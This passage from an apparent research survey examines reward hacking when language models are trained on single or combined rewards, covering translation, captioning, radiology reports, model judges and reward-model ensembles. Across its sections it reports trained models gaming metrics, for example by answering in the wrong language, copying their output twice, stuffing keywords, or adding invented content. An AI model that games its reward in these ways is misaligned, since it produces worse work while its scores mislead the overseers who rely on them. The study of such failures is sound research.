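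In their later work on bandits, Pasunuru and colleagues did have people rate a single-reward model. For each of two tasks, writing questions and turning database facts into text, workers scored 200 samples from 1 to 5 on relevance and coherence. Relevance meant how clearly a question pointed to the right answer, or how well a description covered the facts. Coherence included fluency and logic.

| Training | Questions: relevance | Questions: coherence | Facts: relevance | Facts: coherence |
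|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L only | 4.28 | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Alternating rewards | 4.40 | 4.48 | 4.68 | 4.79 |
| Single bandit | 4.56 | 4.49 | 4.79 | 4.78 |
| Hierarchical bandit | 4.55 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.80 |

The bandits were significantly better than the other two models on relevance, but their largest lead over the ROUGE-L-only model was only 0.28 points for questions and 0.20 for facts. Coherence barely changed. Alternation, which needs no bandit, beat the ROUGE-L-only model on relevance by 0.12 points for questions and 0.07 for facts, but the paper reports no significance test for this difference. On topics missing from the training data, the hierarchical bandit scored 3.68 for relevance and alternation scored 3.49. That comparison did not include the ROUGE-L-only model.

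People did not rate the supervised model on either task, so we cannot tell from these figures whether training on ROUGE-L did any harm. The high coherence scores suggest it did little. For questions, the reward raised ROUGE-L by only 0.25 points, compared with 4.2 in the experiment by Scialom and colleagues. There may have been hardly any gaming for the other rewards to prevent.

Pasunuru and colleagues' results for questions contradict the claim they use to motivate their method, that training on one metric improves mostly that metric. QPP is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the question paraphrases the reference question, and QAP is the probability that a question-answering program gets the right answer.

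| Reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | QPP | QAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 17.88 | 22.38 | 46.39 | 28.83 | 54.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 18.03 | 22.55 | 46.64 | 29.09 | 55.07 |
| QPP | 17.90 | 22.55 | 46.68 | 30.10 | 55.50 |
| QAP | 18.22 | 22.69 | 46.65 | 30.03 | 57.60 |
| All three, alternating | 18.36 | 22.55 | 46.75 | 30.03 | 56.51 |
| All three, single bandit | 18.68 | 22.88 | 46.80 | 30.15 | 56.92 |

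Training on any one reward alone improved every metric. Training on QPP or QAP raised ROUGE-L very slightly more than training on ROUGE-L did. The claim fits QAP best, since training on QAP raised the QAP score by 3.35 points and each of the other scores by much less.

The model trained on QAP also matched or beat the ROUGE-L model on every metric in the table, so it would have been a stronger baseline for the bandits. It was the natural model for people to rate, because the workers' definition of relevance is close to what QAP measures. The bandits' higher relevance could come mainly from having QAP among their rewards. Still, Hosking and Riedel found that a question-answering reward can produce badly worded questions, so people might not have preferred the QAP model either.

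The results for the database facts support the claim slightly more. On unfamiliar topics, the entailment reward raised the entailment score from 88.16 to 90.57, while BLEU fell from 22.56 to 22.49. The translation edit rate, which measures the changes needed to turn the output into the reference, worsened from 71.02 to 72.29. But METEOR and ROUGE-L improved a little, so even here the gains were not limited to the entailment score.

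The bandits' entailment scores on familiar topics averaged 100.13 and 100.21. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so these averages presumably include the length factor from Pasunuru and Bansal's earlier entailment reward. If so, some of the gain may reflect longer descriptions. On the same topics, alternation scored worse than ROUGE-L training on BLEU (63.00 against 63.35) and on the edit rate, but people rated its text slightly higher.

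Adding rewards can also make a model worse. The question-writing model that Hosking and Riedel trained on two rewards got lower human ratings than its starting model. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can happen even when each reward measures something useful. They trained a model on mathematics problems, whose answers a program could check without relying on anyone's opinion. The model got equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and staying within a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the score for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Short, well-formatted wrong answers were easy to produce and earned two of the three points.

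### Choosing among finished translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, made the comparison without training a model. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, write 128 translations of each text, then used metrics to choose one. A metric that needs no reference translation can score each candidate directly. When a metric needed a reference, they used the other candidates as substitutes and chose the translation with the highest average score against them, a procedure called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

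The model is the same throughout, so any difference in quality comes from the selection. For each of six language pairs, raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages and weighted each error by severity, giving scores from 0 (no errors) to 25. The same rater scored every version of a given passage.

Choosing translations by a single learned metric did not generally beat the greedy translation, and in some languages it was significantly worse. Choosing by an ensemble of learned and overlap metrics was significantly better than the greedy translation over all six language pairs (p < 0.001), and it was the best system on every pair except English–Hindi.

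The ensemble ranked the 128 candidates separately by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Using ranks avoids the problem of metrics having different scales. It also limits how much an extreme score on one metric can help a candidate. With two metrics, a translation that comes first on one and hundredth on the other has an average rank of 50.5, which is worse than that of a translation that comes twentieth on both.

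Results by type of text are available for two language pairs. The table compares the greedy translation with three ways of choosing among candidate translations. The first uses the learned metric MetricX alone. The second shortlists 32 candidates with MetricX-QE, a version that needs no reference, and then chooses among them with MetricX. The third, in the last column, uses the ensemble. Lower scores are better.

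| Text | Greedy | MetricX | MetricX-QE, then MetricX | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German: news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
| English–German: user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| English–German: social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| English–German: speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English: news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English: user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
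| Chinese–English: manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

The ensemble beat the greedy translation on five of the seven types of text, while the two related metrics together did worse than the greedy translation on five. Each row covers only part of the 400 passages, so the individual figures are unreliable. Still, we would expect this pattern if related metrics share errors.

Choosing translations by a single metric mainly harmed accuracy. In the Chinese–English user reviews, choosing by MetricX lowered the score for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the score for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. Choosing by the ensemble gave 0.34 for fluency errors and 1.35 for accuracy errors. In one example, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet and will go out in the afternoon, but in the translation chosen by MetricX, the item is not in stock. XCOMET-XXL, another learned metric,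 also gave this translation a high score. Two other metrics scored it below the greedy translation, and choosing by the ensemble gave an accurate version.

Kovacs and colleagues also tested the common practice of using one metric for selection and another for evaluation. People rated the translations chosen with MetricX-QE lower than the greedy ones, but six other learned metrics scored them higher, evidently because those metrics share some of MetricX-QE's errors.

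Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older translation models made more fluency errors, which choosing by a metric could remove. In their own study, people rated the greedy translations above the human references in all six pairs, so there was less to gain, and the metrics' errors on accuracy mattered more.

This is good evidence that varied metrics can correct each other's errors, but only one person rated each translation, and selection tests the metrics less severely than training does. Choosing the highest-scoring of 128 candidates on a fixed metric keeps the KL divergence from the original model below about 3.9, and it can only pick translations that the model already writes. Training can move the model further from the original and make a rare text common, such as the hotel review that BLEURT scored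 highly for almost any input.

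## One reward against several, scored by model judges and benchmarks

Most recent experiments with language models use few human raters or none. Instead, researchers check the trained model with metrics outside the reward, with benchmarks, or with a model judge, which is a language model that scores texts or picks the better of two. Many combinations of rewards are easier to compare this way, but these checks are also automatic scores and may have the same faults as the reward.

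### Two rewards that did not prevent gaming

Ichihara and colleagues ran their Japanese translation experiment on three small language models, with BLEURT and readability as joint rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of its starting model, considering both accuracy and readability. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference. GRPO adds the raw rewards together, while MO-GRPO first rescales them to have the same spread.

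| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
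| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

The Llama model gamed the readability score even though the reward also included BLEURT. It simplified one passage in English instead of translating it into Japanese. The output, which begins "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology", scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation of the same passage scored 0.40 on readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. A plain sum of the two scores gives the English text 1.56 and the Japanese text 1.09, because the English text's lead of 0.59 in readability outweighs its deficit of 0.12 in BLEURT.

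If these two texts were the only outputs in a group, MO-GRPO would give both an advantage of zero, because each would be one standard deviation above the group mean on one reward and one below it on the other. Normalisation alone would therefore remove the incentive to switch to English without adding one to write Japanese.

Plain GRPO lowered BLEURT for all three models, yet the judge preferred the trained Sarashina model to its starting version in 66% of cases and slightly preferred the trained Qwen model. The gain in readability may have outweighed the loss in accuracy, or the judge may have missed the errors. The team had no human ratings to settle this, which they list as a limitation.

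The results also depended on how far training pushed the model. With two sampled outputs per input, plain GRPO improved Sarashina on both rewards, raising BLEURT from 0.66 to 0.67 and readability from 0.70 to 0.77. With six outputs and the same number of rewards, readability reached 0.87 but BLEURT fell to 0.64.

In a second experiment, on English–Chinese translation, the team repaired the faulty metric instead. After plain GRPO on BLEURT and a different readability score, a language detector classified 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs as not Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. The team then gave any output that was not in Chinese a very bad readability score. The table shows the effect for each method.

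| Training of the Llama model | Not Chinese, original reward | Win rate, original reward | Not Chinese, repaired reward | Win rate, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Fixing the metric helped plain GRPO about as much as normalising the rewards did, and doing both helped little more than doing either alone. Normalisation has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to know the metric's fault beforehand.

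These experiments do not show that two rewards beat one. The team trained Sarashina on BLEURT alone, which raised BLEURT to 0.70, but they report no win rate for that model. On a third task, following general instructions, one reward came from a model that tends to favour long answers and the other favoured answers close to the reference in length, so the two largely cancelled out. After MO-GRPO training, a Llama model scored 5.28 on the reward model, against 5.26 before, and its length score stayed at 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues call this the best behaviour when rewards conflict. It avoids gaming, but training achieved almost nothing on either measure.

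### Translation with each reward alone

*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) includes the single-reward runs that this comparison needs. It used GRPO to train Qwen models to translate between Chinese and English, with three rewards: BLEU, COMETKiwi (a learned metric that compares the translation with the source and needs no reference), and their sum. Each run also rewarded a correct output format. XCOMET, a learned metric that uses both source and reference, was not part of any reward. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

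| Reward | Chinese–English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | English–Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Sum | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Only training on the sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi raised all three scores in both translation directions. Training on BLEU alone lowered both learned metrics for Chinese–English, which suggests gaming, and adding COMETKiwi prevented this drop. The sum also produced higher BLEU scores than BLEU alone, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, in both directions for this model and for a 3-billion-parameter model. COMETKiwi may have helped the model find better translations, some of which also matched the references.

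The comparison with COMETKiwi alone is less favourable to joint rewards. On XCOMET, COMETKiwi alone beat the sum in three of the four comparisons and trailed by 0.1 in the fourth. The sum always wins on the reported average of all three metrics, but two of those metrics are the rewards being summed. XCOMET is not neutral either, because it belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi and may share its errors. These scores support adding COMETKiwi to BLEU, but leave unclear whether adding BLEU to COMETKiwi helps.

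*Mending the Holes* uses a related metric, MetricX, without references as its base reward for translation between many languages. In early tests, a very small model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as the reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. Larger models did not learn this trick but gamed the metric in other ways.

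The researchers added two rewards. One detects the language of the output and gives the lowest possible score if the language is wrong. The other pairs words of similar meaning in the source and the translation, and penalises unpaired words in either text. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, averaged over translation from seven languages into many others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that works across writing systems. The researchers gave XCOMET's minimum score to any output in the wrong language.

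| Reward | spBLEU | XCOMET | Wrong language | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 4.0% | 79 |
| All three | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.4% | 65 |

With the language check, XCOMET rose by five points while spBLEU fell below its starting value. The drop in spBLEU alone does not prove that the translations got worse, but they were also much longer than the references, which averaged 62 tokens. One of the paper's examples, a translation about safety in gymnastics, added an invented clause about athletes not having to worry and received a very high MetricX score. Matching words against the source brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU by nearly six points, but XCOMET fell slightly. A researcher who used only XCOMET as the held-out measure would therefore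 have chosen the model that adds material.

The same conflict affects the choice of weight. As the weight on word matching rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU improved from 12.88 to 19.71, while XCOMET fell from 73.58 to 72.53 and MetricX also got worse. At 25, all three were worse than at 20. The researchers chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than learned metrics related to the reward.

### Captions that are useful or readable

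Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, compared ways of training a model to write detailed image captions. They scored captions on three benchmarks. CaptionQA tests how well a language model can answer questions about an image from the caption alone. CapArena uses pairwise comparisons, which reward fluent writing, and DCScore measures whether a caption is correct and complete. The models in this table all started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

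| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL-3B | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap-3B | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| Three joint rewards | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

Another team trained CapRL-3B, an earlier model, with a reward based on how accurately a language model answered questions using only its captions. CapRL-3B gained 12.6 points on CaptionQA and lost 16.6 on CapArena, and its captions tripled in length. Its caption for a photo of a carved pumpkin is a numbered list that runs until it is cut off, and it includes a piece of paper with the number 4, which the human description does not mention.

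RubiCap-3B learned from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that several strong models wrote for each image. It improved only slightly on two benchmarks and not at all on DCScore. A larger RubiCap model improved more, by 1.1 points on CaptionQA, 9.0 on CapArena and 4.5 on DCScore.

Ye and colleagues compute their joint rewards with a model judge that splits each caption into short statements. The precision reward is the share of statements that are true and "pointable", meaning a person could point to the thing in the image. The recall reward is the share of a reference caption's statements that the caption covers. The language reward rates clarity, fluency and coherence, but drops to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Training normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does.

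The resulting model improved on all three benchmarks, but its CaptionQA score was 7.6 points below CapRL-3B's. The model also misdescribed the pumpkin, giving it a triangular nose and a small round eye, whereas the human description has one triangular eye and a wide smile.

CapRL-3B differs from this model in more than its reward, so the experiments that removed one component at a time are better evidence. Those experiments weighted the three rewards equally.

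| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Plain GRPO on the sum | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| "Pointable" condition removed | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

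Without the language reward, the model behaved much like CapRL-3B, with longer captions, better scores for content and a much lower CapArena score. This is good evidence that a reward for one quality can prevent damage that rewards for other qualities cause. However, the language reward also lowered the other two scores by more than a point each.

Removing the recall reward made little difference. The only sizeable change was seven points on CapArena, which may be noise. What appears to be the same full model scores −12.0 on CapArena in one of the paper's tables and −19.0 in another, with identical DCScore and length.

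The last two rows show that using several rewards is not enough on its own. Simply adding the three rewards produced a model that was worse than the starting one on every benchmark. So did removing the "pointable" condition from the precision reward, even with all three rewards and the normalisation still in place. Without that condition, the model filled its captions with remarks such as that an image of three stones "evokes a sense of calm and tranquility". Such remarks are fluent and give a judge little reason to mark them as false, so the precision and language rewards could both favour the same empty text.

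Another weakness was that much of the balance between the qualities depended on one hand-set length limit. Without it, average caption length fell to 81, probably because captions that make fewer claims contain fewer errors, and DCScore fell to 39.0. Increasing the limit from two to three times the reference length raised DCScore and CaptionQA slightly but lowered CapArena to −62.7.

### Radiology reports

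Researchers who train models to write reports on chest X-rays often use RadGraph F1 as a reward. A program extracts clinical terms and the relations between them from the generated report and the reference, then measures the overlap. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training with this reward raised only RadGraph F1 and produced very short reports. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes a different exploit, in which a string of common medical keywords scores higher than a readable report.

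Other single rewards did much better. In the first of these papers, training on any one of three other metrics, including GLEU (a relative of BLEU), improved every metric tested. In *REVA-PO*, training on BLEU-4 gave better results than training on RadGraph F1 on every measure except RadGraph F1 itself. Replacing a poor reward can therefore be enough, without adding a second one.

*EditGRPO* (2025) tested the effect of adding more rewards. It checked the results with a score that covers 14 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung, and weights them equally, however rare they are.

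| Rewards | Score for the 14 findings (%) |
|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 5.3 |
| RadGraph and RaTE | 3.6 |
| RadGraph, RaTE and overall score for findings | 6.1 |
| The same three and a bonus for rare findings | 5.5 |

RaTE, like RadGraph, compares medical terms. Using both made the model worse at naming the right findings, as one would expect if the two rewards miss similar things. The third reward fixed this, but it uses the same 14 findings as the test metric and differs mainly in how it averages them, so using it is close to training on that metric. The fourth reward was meant to help with rare findings, but the score fell. All these scores are very low, and one run of each version would not show whether a difference of half a point is real.

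Joint rewards are still common in this field. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) combines RadGraph scores with three rewards for covering the right body parts and findings. None of the four directly rewards readable prose, which the keyword reports in *REVA-PO* lacked.

### What a model judge can miss

The earlier covariance formula also applies to a judge. If the judge's score is the true quality $q$ plus an error $e$, then under KL-penalised training on a reward $r$ its average changes at the rate

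$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q + e] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q, r) + \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(e, r)$$

The change in a judge's score is the change in quality plus an error term, which is positive when the judge overrates the same texts as the reward does. If that term is large enough, the score rises while quality falls. This can happen even when the judge is accurate on average. Kovacs and colleagues found a case in which six learned metrics preferred translations that people rated lower.

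A model used as a judge may share errors with a model used as a reward. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested an early version of COMETKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a benchmark for reward models, where the task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher. On the harder examples, the metric did about as well as much larger reward models for German and better than them for Chinese. Metrics and reward models can evidently learn to predict the same human ratings, so they may also learn the same mistakes.

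The risk is greatest when one company's models fill several roles. In the captioning work, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini calculated the rewards and GPT-5-mini wrote the reference captions. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 calculate a new combined evaluation score, using nearly the same instructions as the reward. A rise in that score is little help in detecting gaming, because a caption that exploits the instructions would probably get both a high reward and a high evaluation score. The summary experiment with SAW had the same problem.

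Ye and colleagues report that their combined score ranks captioning models almost exactly as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.956. This supports using the score to compare different models, but it does not test whether the score stays accurate for a model trained on nearly the same criteria. They also found that training worked with each of the three judges they tried. The 7-billion-parameter model's CapArena score was 28.5 when trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 41.7 with GPT-5.4. The stronger judge may make fewer mistakes, or its preferences may be closer to those of the judge behind CapArena. All three judges come from OpenAI, so the comparison does not show how much the results depend on that company's models.

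Results can be hard to interpret even when the judge played no part in training. In the Japanese experiment, MO-GRPO left Qwen's BLEURT score unchanged and raised its readability score by only 0.01, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations 88.8% of the time. Training may have improved the translations in ways that neither metric detects. The judge may also have consistently favored a small change in style, which could produce a high win rate because the rate counts how often a text wins, not by how much.

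In the Chinese results, the judge may also sometimes have rated fluent English above a clumsy Chinese translation, even though the task was to translate into Chinese. After plain GRPO, the Llama model won 33.2% of comparisons, although only about 31% of its outputs registered as Chinese. Ties counted as half a win could explain part of the difference, as could short Chinese sentences that the language detector missed.

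*Mending the Holes* is the only one of these studies to use both human ratings and a judge that wasn't part of the reward. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave the starting model an average score of 57.25 and the model trained on all three rewards 67.03. Human raters also preferred the trained model, by 42% to 24% for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and 51% to 10% for English–Kannada. Neither Gemini nor the human raters evaluated the version without word matching, which XCOMET scored slightly higher, so we don't know whether Gemini would have detected the added material.

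## Reward ensembles and constraints tested against a simulated true reward

Some researchers avoid the errors of model judges by simulating the true reward. They take a large reward model, called the gold model, and define its score as the true quality of a text. The gold model compares pairs of texts and labels the better one, as human raters would. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels, then optimise a text generator against the proxy while recording the gold score. Gold scores require only computing time, so the researchers can measure quality as often as they like and see when it starts to fall.

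### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. Each proxy in the main experiment learned from 90,000 comparisons. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model that follows instructions, either by best-of-N sampling or by PPO without a KL penalty. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

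$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial rise, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper fall. Under best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under PPO, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

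Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

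They also attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the proxy's scoring errors on texts unlike those in its training data, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only slow the gold score's rise. As with combined metrics, several proxies can prevent the fall only if their errors on these texts differ.

### One quality or several

Researchers combine several rewards in two ways. An ensemble consists of reward models that all predict the same judgement, so if two members disagree about a text, at least one is wrong. A composite reward adds up measures of different qualities, such as fluency and accuracy. These measures can differ without either being wrong, because a fluent summary can be inaccurate.

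This affects how to combine the scores. Penalising disagreement makes sense for an ensemble, where disagreement is a sign of error. In a composite reward, the same penalty would lower a summary's score for being more fluent than accurate. Averaging can cancel random errors in an ensemble, but in a composite reward it also sets how much each quality counts.

Some work combines several rewards both to measure different things and to estimate one overall judgement. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), for example, tries to reproduce a gold model's score from simple features such as length, repetition and relevance.

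### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ reward models. The first is the mean, $\bar r(y)$. The others are more cautious:

$$r_{\text{worst}}(y) = \min_i r_i(y), \qquad r_{\text{penalised}}(y) = \bar r(y) - \kappa\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(y) - \bar r(y)\big)^2$$

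The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, and the penalised rule takes the mean score and subtracts the variance multiplied by a weight $\kappa$. Suppose five reward models each give an ordinary answer a score of 1. Four of them give a bad answer 0.5, but the fifth mistakenly gives it 4. The bad answer has the higher mean, 1.2, but its worst-case score is only 0.5, and its penalised score with $\kappa = 0.5$ is 0.22. Both rules therefore rank the ordinary answer higher, since it scores 1 under each.

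A cautious rule can also underrate a good answer. If four models score an excellent answer 3 and the fifth mistakenly scores it 0, the worst-case rule ranks it below the ordinary answer. The penalised rule still gives it 1.68.

The gold model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, differing only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples. In most tests, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold model's labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

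With best-of-N sampling and N up to 12,500, all three rules beat the average result of the single proxies. They improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. When labels were noisy, the gold score eventually declined with the mean rule but not with either cautious rule.

Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret, because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. The paper also reports how often the gold model preferred an ensemble's answer to a single proxy's. These are the win rates with noisy labels, in percent:

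| Proxy size and method | Mean | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-N | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-N | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

Under best-of-N sampling, simply averaging the ensemble members' rewards gave most of the benefit. Under PPO, penalising disagreement between members added another seven or eight points, probably because PPO moves further from the starting model and can find texts that one member scores too highly. The variance between members of a 44-million-parameter ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when it also penalised disagreement.

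Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the fall in gold score under PPO but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to the ensemble prevented the fall without noticeably lowering the final score. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final score.

The published examples show a limit of this success. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the model trained on a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The models trained with the cautious rules did not repeat themselves, but one put Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. It is south of Seattle and much closer. Coste and colleagues call the cautious rules' answers strong, and they do read better, but combining five small proxies cannot correct a wrong location that none of them can detect.

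### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles trained on human preferences. They had no gold model that defined the truth, so they scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those preferences.

They mainly wanted to know how different the members of an ensemble need to be. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text, and is then fine-tuned in a shorter stage to predict preferences. The team pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each one five times. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

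The reward models had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data but often disagreed about which summary was best. The largest ones predicted preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% of the time if they did not.

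Separate pretraining helps because a reward model's errors come partly from how it represents text, which it learns mostly before fine-tuning. Models that share pretraining tend to overrate the same texts. When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave those choices 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. In the earlier formula for averaging errors, separate pretraining lowers the correlation $\rho$ between the ensemble members' errors.

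The table shows results from PPO training on Reddit summaries with the weakest KL penalty. The scores come from the larger reward model, and the ensembles use the mean of five members.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

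Both kinds of ensemble beat single models at every size. With the largest models, separate pretraining brought a further gain under the median (2.43 against 2.21) but not under the mean. With the smallest models, even separate pretraining did not prevent gaming. Reducing the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the separately pretrained ensemble's score from −0.37 to −0.82.

PaLM 2 detected more gaming than the larger reward model did, which is direct evidence for the concern about related judges. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward can overestimate the results.

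They also found changes in the text that every member of an ensemble rewarded. The assistant began answering in lists about half the time, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

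Neither cautious rule can stop such changes, because the lowest score is still high and the variance is small, as when two overlap metrics both overrate a text. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for texts close to the training data, but training can move the policy toward texts where all members make the same wrong extrapolation. They identified these changes by comparing the outputs with the preference data, without human ratings, so it is uncertain whether the changes lowered quality, since some readers may prefer lists.

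The worst-case rule also requires the reward models' scores to share a baseline, which training doesn't guarantee. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between two texts' scores for the same input, so subtracting 10 from all its scores for one input leaves its training loss unchanged. That model would then always supply the minimum for that input, and the other members would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores near zero, but they still found the minimum worse overall than the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

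Later work has mainly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each member, and favors taking the minimum of the members' rewards. Sharing most of the network should make the members' errors more alike. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members had only separate final layers resisted reward hacking less well than ensembles whose members each had small trainable additions throughout the network.

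### The limit set by the data

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons, and the amount of data may itself limit how much training can safely gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a bound on the gain in true reward, $\Delta$, in a simplified model:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

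Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across texts, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed in training, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all texts that would be possible answers to a given input. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the bound. The limit set by the data rises slowly with more comparisons. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%.

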